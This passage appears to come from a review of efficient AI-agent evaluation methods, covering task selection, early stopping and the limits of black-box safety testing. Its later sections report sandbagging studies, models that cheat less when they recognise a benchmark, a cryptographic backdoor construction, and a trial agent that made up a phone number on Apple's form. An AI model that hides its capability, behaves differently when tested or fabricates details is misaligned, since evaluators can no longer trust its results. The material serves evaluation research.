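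The best-known algorithm in the comparison is Elo, the rating system from chess. It treats each round as a game that the higher-scoring agent wins. An agent rated 400 points above another is expected to beat it about ten times as often as it loses. Soft Condorcet Optimization also gives each agent a rating, but adjusts the ratings to reduce a smoothed count of the pairs of agents that the ranking orders differently from the results.

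Lanctot and colleagues ran the algorithms on artificial data with 50 tasks and on results from 57 Atari games, with eight agents in each case. In the artificial data, each task has its own ranking of the agents, which may be close to the true overall ranking (low variation) or quite different from it (high variation). The average errors for the top three over 10,000 rounds were as follows:

| Algorithm | How it picks tasks | Low variation | High variation | Atari |
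|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | at random | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo | at random | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet | at random | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Proportional representation | from a small set that represents the rest | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Nash averaging | favours tasks on which agents score badly | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

Elo was reliable throughout, and Soft Condorcet was clearly best on Atari. Neither method chooses tasks, so their results show the value of combining scores well. Nobody knows the true ranking of the Atari agents, so Lanctot and colleagues used the ranking that disagrees least with the 57 separate games. This favours Soft Condorcet, which is designed to find something close to that ranking. Someone who cares about average scores might want a different one.

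Choosing tasks helped most when the tasks ranked the agents very differently. In those cases, proportional representation had the lowest error, apparently because a small set of representative tasks reflects the whole benchmark well. On Atari, its error was 6% lower than that of an algorithm using the same voting rule but picking tasks at random. Nash averaging did badly because it concentrated on tasks that were hard for the agents, and the agents' ranking on those tasks can differ greatly from their overall ranking. Only three of the 17 algorithms in the study choose tasks based on earlier results, and Lanctot and colleagues leave better ways of doing so to future work.

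### Stopping runs early

An evaluator can also save money by starting every task but stopping some runs early. In one software-repair run that *EarlyEval* describes, the agent made the correct one-line fix at step 23 and then spent 22 more steps on tests. *EarlyEval* trains two classifiers on past runs by other agents, one to predict success and one to predict failure. The classifiers use signs such as repeated actions, error messages and how long ago the agent last edited a file. After each step, if either classifier is confident enough, the evaluator stops the run and records the predicted result.

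On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the method stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted 95% of those correctly. This removed 26% of steps and changed agents' scores by an average of 1.1 percentage points. Of the 16 agents, 13 kept the same rank. A lower confidence threshold removed 63% of steps but changed the scores by 4.1 points.

The method was less accurate for new kinds of agent. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the success classifier was correct only 61% to 69% of the time at the lower thresholds when its training data included no agent with the same scaffold (the software that connects a language model to its tools). Predictions of failure were more reliable, so the ranking test on TerminalBench used only those. When the training data included no agent with the same language model, the agents' scores fell by an average of 2.0 points, and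 those of the top three fell by 3.6, 1.2 and 4.6. This is partly because a wrong prediction of failure can only lower a score, and good agents have more successes that can be mispredicted. Strong agents may also recover from situations in which earlier ones gave up.

*EarlyEval* recommends the method for comparing versions of an agent during development, not for official scores. The method also needs completed runs on the same benchmark. Stopping early loses more for someone who wants to describe an agent's behaviour, because the steps that were not run may include side effects. If the agent had deleted a user's file at step 40, an evaluator who stopped at step 23 would have recorded only a success.

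### When random choice wins

Methods that learn from earlier models may fail on a model better than any of those earlier ones. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, tested this on public leaderboard results. They used 30 earlier models to choose 10% of the questions in each of seven benchmarks, then estimated other models' full scores from those questions alone.

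The paper's own method, mRMR++, starts with the question whose results are most informative about the overall score. It then adds questions that are also informative but overlap little with those already chosen, and uses regression to predict the overall score from the answers. Anchor Points, an older method, groups questions that the earlier models answered alike and picks one from each group. gp-IRT combines this kind of grouping with a statistical model of each question's difficulty and each model's ability.

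In the harder test, the earlier models all came from the bottom half of the leaderboard and the tested models from the top 30%. The typical errors, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Method | Tested models similar to the earlier ones | Tested models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| gp-IRT | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Random questions, plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 |
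| Random questions with a correction (AIPW) | 3.0 | 3.6 |

With stronger models, a plain average over random questions beat every method that selected questions. It also put 12% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 24% for mRMR++. mRMR++ chooses questions of medium difficulty for the earlier models, so a much stronger model may get nearly all of them right. The regression was fitted without any such model, so it predicts a score closer to those of the earlier models.

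Ling, Zhong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Random Is Almost Enough?* (November 2026), using 70 benchmarks, ten of them for agents. On the agent benchmarks, the error averaged over samples of 2% to 50% of the tasks was 6.1 points for random choice, 6.0 for ZipBench, 6.3 for TinyBenchmarks and 8.3 for Anchor Points. Even the best of these methods was therefore only 0.1 points better than random choice, although they need results from other models and random choice does not.

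Random choice does have occasional bad draws, and Ling and colleagues explain why testing more models doesn't average them away. Most models succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so if the sample happens to be easy, nearly all of their scores come out too high. Their method, BestRand, looks for a sample without this problem:

1. Draw a random pool four times as large as the sample needed.
2. Run five other models, called probes, on every task in the pool.
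3. Draw 128 random samples from the pool.
4. Keep the one on which the probes' average scores are closest to their averages over the whole pool.

With 10% of the tasks from the agent benchmarks, BestRand had an average error of 4.8 points, compared with 5.5 for random choice. Random choice would need about 12.6% of the tasks to be as accurate, so BestRand saves about a fifth of the runs. BestRand was also more accurate in a test where the tested models were stronger than the probes, which included other benchmarks as well. Its error there was 1.7 points, compared with 2.0 for random choice and at least 2.4 for the methods that learn from past results.

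The probes can take more runs than the smaller sample saves. For a 10% sample, the pool is 40% of the benchmark, so running five probes on it takes as many runs as running the whole benchmark twice. If a probe run takes as much compute as any other run, an evaluator with one new agent would do better to run the whole benchmark. BestRand makes more sense if the probes take little compute, if their results already exist, or if many agents will use the same sample.

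### Replies to the case for random choice

Bowyer and colleagues do not conclude that evaluators should choose tasks at random. Developers often test models that closely resemble earlier ones, such as successive versions from the same training run, and on similar models mRMR++ had little more than half the error of random choice. It also had a lower error on models from a company or family new to it, at 1.9 points compared with 3.3 for random choice. It did poorly on models stronger than the earlier ones, which are what evaluators of the newest agents usually have to test.

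Past results can still help with a stronger model if the evaluator uses them to correct the score on a random sample instead of to choose the questions. AIPW, the most accurate method in the harder test, does this. Suppose a model gets 64% on a random tenth of the questions, and a regression on the earlier models' answers predicts 62% on those questions and 58% on the rest. The sample seems to be four points easier than the rest, which makes up nine-tenths of the benchmark, so the estimate falls by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points, to 60.4%. If the earlier models are a poor guide, the correction is less useful, but the estimate is still based on a random sample of the new model's answers.

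Another possible reply is that the selection methods in these comparisons choose all their questions before the new model answers any. An adaptive test could switch to harder questions if the model were getting everything right. Bowyer and colleagues mention several such tests but did not include them, so their results do not show whether adapting would have prevented the large errors.

Selection has held up better on some agent benchmarks. *EarlyEval* cites earlier work in which running only tasks of medium difficulty kept agents in nearly the same order, even with new scaffolds and over time. A selection can preserve a ranking without giving accurate scores, because the chosen tasks may be harder than average for every agent.

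All these comparisons measure how well a method estimates or ranks overall scores. Random choice is good at that because every task has the same chance of being in the sample. The chain of three capabilities that random exploration completed in 3% of its sequences is a different kind of problem, because the evaluator had to find a situation that was not on any list. Random sampling's success on benchmarks is weak evidence of how well it would do on that kind of problem.

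### Comparing agents or describing one

To compare two agents, an evaluator should usually give both the same tasks. If the sample is too easy, both scores rise, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the error. For two agents with similar pass rates, sharing a sample reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between their results on the same task. Suppose each agent passes about half the tasks and attempts 100 of them. The difference between their scores is typically off by 7.1 points if they attempt separate random samples, but by 5.0 points if they share one and the correlation is 0.5.

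In that example, sharing the tasks halves the variance, a bigger gain than the 15% to 28% of labels that Liu and colleagues saved by choosing tasks well. An evaluator can sometimes do both. The methods of Liu, Bowyer and Ling and their colleagues use other models' results to choose tasks, so every new agent can attempt the same ones. Lanctot and colleagues put both agents on the same task in each round. Tasks are harder to share in the original form of active testing, which selects questions on which the surrogate disagrees with one particular model. Each model then gets its own questions, and the weights correct the bias in each score but can't make the errors cancel when the scores are compared.

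Describing one agent's behavior in detail requires different runs from estimating its average score. In the Neyman example, the evaluator moves runs away from the group of tasks that the agent nearly always passes. With 17 runs there instead of 50, the chance of seeing none of its one-in-a-hundred failures rises from 61% to 84%. This is right for estimating the average, which such rare failures hardly affect, but not for finding out what goes wrong. Selecting tasks from a fixed suite also can't fill gaps in the suite, such as the missing test of a cleaning robot with a low battery and the vacuum in another room. An evaluator who wants both to compare agents and to describe each one could run the same sample of tasks on every agent, then use the rest of the budget to question each agent separately and leave those results out of the score.

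## Behaviour that chosen queries can miss

Each query sets only some of the conditions that affect what the agent does, however well the evaluator chooses it. A robot may also respond to the weather, or to signs that someone is testing it. A learned model of the robot that leaves out these conditions can fit every test result and still be wrong about what the robot does in its owner's home.

### Conditions the query does not set

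Vishal Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculated how wrong an evaluator can be about an agent that behaves badly when some hidden condition holds and otherwise behaves exactly like a safe agent. (He is not the Srivastava who directs the Arizona State laboratory.) One of his examples is a self-driving car whose tests include hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time.

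Suppose the condition holds in a share *ε* of the tests and in at least a share *δ* of real use. Whatever method the evaluator uses to estimate the rate of harm from *m* randomly drawn tests, the expected error on either the safe agent or the unsafe one is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

where *L* is how much worse the agent does, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the condition holds. If it snows in one test in 1,000 and on half of the owner's trips, and the car always leaves the road in snow and never otherwise, then after 100 tests there is a 90% chance that the evaluator has not seen it drive in snow. The formula gives a minimum error of 11 percentage points. To have a 95% chance of seeing snow even once, the evaluator needs about 3,000 tests.

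An evaluator who suspects that snow causes a fault can avoid the problem by starting every run in a snowstorm. PCML would also find the fault if "it is snowing" were in its vocabulary. Choosing queries therefore overcomes this first bound only for conditions that somebody thought to include.

Srivastava's second theorem covers evaluators who choose each test in the light of earlier results. It assumes that bad inputs are scattered at random, so that every new query has the same chance *ε* of hitting one whatever the earlier answers were. This is like the robot with one bad starting state in 1,000, and choosing cleverly doesn't help. But the guaranteed error is also much smaller:

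$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

With the same numbers, this is about 0.02 percentage points. If the bad inputs are scattered at random, they are on average as rare in real use as in the tests, so an evaluator who called the car safe would be nearly right about its failure rate.

Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a case where bad inputs are rare in tests but common in use, even when the evaluator chooses the tests. Whoever supplies the inputs in real use has a secret key for producing bad ones, and no evaluator without the key can find one in a practical amount of time. The result depends on standard but unproven assumptions, and it fails if the evaluator can run the function that the agent uses to check its inputs. The construction describes a deliberately planted backdoor well, but it is a poor description of ordinary weaknesses such as a car's inability to handle snow.

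All three results concern worst cases, and Srivastava points out that they do not imply ordinary trained models behave this way. He leaves open whether chosen tests do better than random ones when the bad inputs follow a pattern. Uesato and colleagues' search for a humanoid's rare falls suggests that chosen tests can do better.

### Agents that recognise a test

A query rarely controls whether the agent has worked out that it is being tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), language models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, which has made safety testing before release less reliable. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Underperforming in a way that hides capabilities is called sandbagging. If an agent sandbagged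 consistently, PCML's pessimistic and optimistic models could agree completely and describe only how it behaves in tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well testers can detect underperformance. One team prepared five language models and trained two of them to hide some of their ability. A second team had to work out which two. It spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five correctly. It wrongly suspected all three honest models and judged only one model fit for deployment, which was one of the two hiding their ability. With another 80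 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

Training was nevertheless the most useful tool. Training on one correct worked answer from the same kind of task restored both underperforming models to full performance, though the testers ran out of time to try this on one of them during the game. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Evaluators who only want to know what a model can do don't need that proof, as long as they have permission to change the model. The evidence comes from one team of testers and ten models, including those in a practice round. Taylor and colleagues also note that underperformance could be easier or harder to find when nobody has trained it into a model directly.

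An agent can recognise a test without acting differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with their decisions in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. An agent that misjudges the purpose of a test may therefore give a more misleading result than one that only notices the test.

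The effect of test awareness also differs between models, even successive versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), one added line told the agent that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complains that the company gives little idea of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

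An evaluator can measure whether signs of a test change an agent's behaviour by adding such a sign to the vocabulary as one more statement. The evaluator then runs each query twice from the same starting state, once with the sign and once without. With 25 runs in each condition, a fall in cheating from 34% to 7% would usually be detectable. Confirming a fall from 57% to 53% would take over 1,000 runs in each.

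This works only for signs of testing that the evaluator knows about and can remove. The simulator may be one such sign. The queries may be another, since few owners ask a robot to put its vacuum away and then clean the floor. Queries chosen to be informative may be easier to recognise as tests than ordinary requests. Measuring how recognisable a test is can also be difficult. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of models by how well they recognise tests could change depending on which model had produced the examples of real use.

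### What 300 clean runs show

An evaluator who has seen no accidents will want to say how rare they must be. Setting the chance of *n* independent clean runs, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for the accident rate *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which was about 11% for 25 runs:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 runs produce no accidents, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below 0.99%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 accident-free runs, or $5,500 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price.

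The bound applies to the mix of situations in the tests. Suppose the 300 runs were 12 queries of 25 runs each, every query had a different starting state, and the owner always starts the robot in the hallway, which is one of the 12. Only 25 of the runs began there, so the bound for this owner is 11%. For all 12 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs a confidence of 99.6%, which raises each bound to about 20%. The tests give no bound for other starting states.

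Choosing runs based on earlier results also violates the formula's assumption that each run has the same chance of an accident whatever happened before. An evaluator who moved to a new place whenever the robot wobbled could record 300 runs without a fall from a robot that often falls. An evaluator who instead tested where it wobbled most and saw no falls would have better evidence of safety than 300 ordinary runs provide, but would need a model of how wobbling relates to falling to turn that evidence into an accident rate.

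The simplest solution is to keep 300 runs out of the active-learning loop and sample their starting states at the frequencies seen in use. The evaluator can still use the results to decide when to stop. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe a sequential test that is just as reliable but, if the agent really lacks the capability, needs on average as much as 40% fewer trials. Suppose the threshold is a 1% accident rate, the agent's true rate is 0.1%, and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of error in either direction. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 630. A sequential test can stop after about 325 runs if there are no accidents, and each accident adds roughly 250 more, so the average is around 400.

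Published evaluations often fall short of this standard. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to existing data and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too few trials to support their policy claims.

More trials don't help if the agent could have succeeded with better tools or instructions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success proves that an agent has a capability, so evaluations give a lower limit on what it can do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds that a failure may not show inability, because the software around the model may later improve, or the model may have deliberately underperformed or recognised the test. The 1% bound therefore applies to what the agent will do under the test conditions, and is weaker evidence of what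 it could do.

### Tasks too long to repeat

Some tasks take days and involve other people, so an evaluator can't reset them or run them 25 times. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for studying a few such tasks in detail, usually in the real world. People may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, and the main result is a close reading of the agent's logs. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate ability, because developers can train for any task precise enough to grade automatically. Benchmarks can also understate it, because an agent may fail at a login check unrelated to the task.

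In the first trial, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of some login details. The trial cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for checking whether Apple had replied.

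The logs showed that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, although it had asked for help with the login details. A pass result alone would have hidden this. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that it was in a test and that they would count avoidable requests for help. They argue that telling the agent this does little harm in a test of ability, because an agent that can publish an app can do so whether or not it knows that someone is watching. But they suspect that the instruction encouraged it to invent the number.

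Other researchers may be unable to reproduce an open-world evaluation. Agents are also hard to compare, because one agent's results can vary more than the difference between two agents, and the internet changes between trials. These evaluations also provide little information about typical performance. One success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, with 95% confidence. Running the App Store trial 25 times would cost about $25,000 and send 25 apps to Apple's reviewers.

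Queries can still help with parts of a long task. An evaluator could save the agent's files and conversation at the point where the form requires a phone number, replace Apple's website with a copy, and run that step 25 times with the instruction about requests for help and 25 times without it. This would test Kapoor and colleagues' suspicion and cost much less than a second full trial. But someone first had to run the whole task and read the logs to learn that the phone number was worth testing.

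### What access to the model's internals adds

An evaluator with access to a model's internal workings might find a hidden condition without having to trigger it in a test. Internal activity gives a weak signal of test recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six open models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Taylor and colleagues' game, similar classifiers correctly flagged one underperforming model but also wrongly flagged honest ones.

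Srivastava proved that an evaluator can overcome his limits with an accurate enough classifier for the hidden condition. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, both when the condition is present and when it is absent, then by his formula the evaluator needs about 62,000 samples to estimate the rate of harm to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. But some of these samples must come from real use. An evaluator who could run the agent on samples from real use and score the results would need only about 740 of them to get the same accuracy by averaging the scores.

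Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, measured what internal access adds to a fixed number of queries. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules that used one to four of ten fields (price, colour and so on). Some copies learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, saw a copy's decisions on ten random inputs, in most cases with one extra source of information, and tried to work out the rule. The percentages of other decisions that its rules predicted correctly were as follows:

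| Information | No explanation trained | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten queries alone | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus a refined gradient method (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus a trace of the model's internal circuits | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Ten queries, vote among rules that fit (no GPT-5.1) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

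Gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the decision, were the only internal information that helped consistently. Zhong and colleagues found that the other tools mostly picked up which fields were present and what they contained, not whether the model used them. Asking the model worked best when it explained itself honestly. With only three queries, the advantage of the refined gradients grew to about ten points. All the methods did badly on rules with four fields, scoring 57% to 61%.

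The last row of the table is for a program with no internal access to the model. The program assumed the right type of rule, drew many candidate rules that fitted the ten answers, and took a vote among them. It did about as well as GPT-5.1 with ordinary gradients, so assuming the right type of rule helped about as much here as internal access. But an evaluator of a real agent would not know the type of rule in advance.

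The ten queries were random, and chosen ones could do much better on the simplest rules. Suppose the decision depends on one field, and the evaluator has found one car that the model would buy and one that it wouldn't. Querying the model on a description with five fields from each car shows which half contains the deciding field, and four queries of this kind are enough to identify it. Zhong and colleagues suggest adaptive querying as a natural next step, particularly for rules with several fields, where random inputs often miss the important cases. Until someone tries it, we know only that gradients added three to five points when the evaluator's queries were random.
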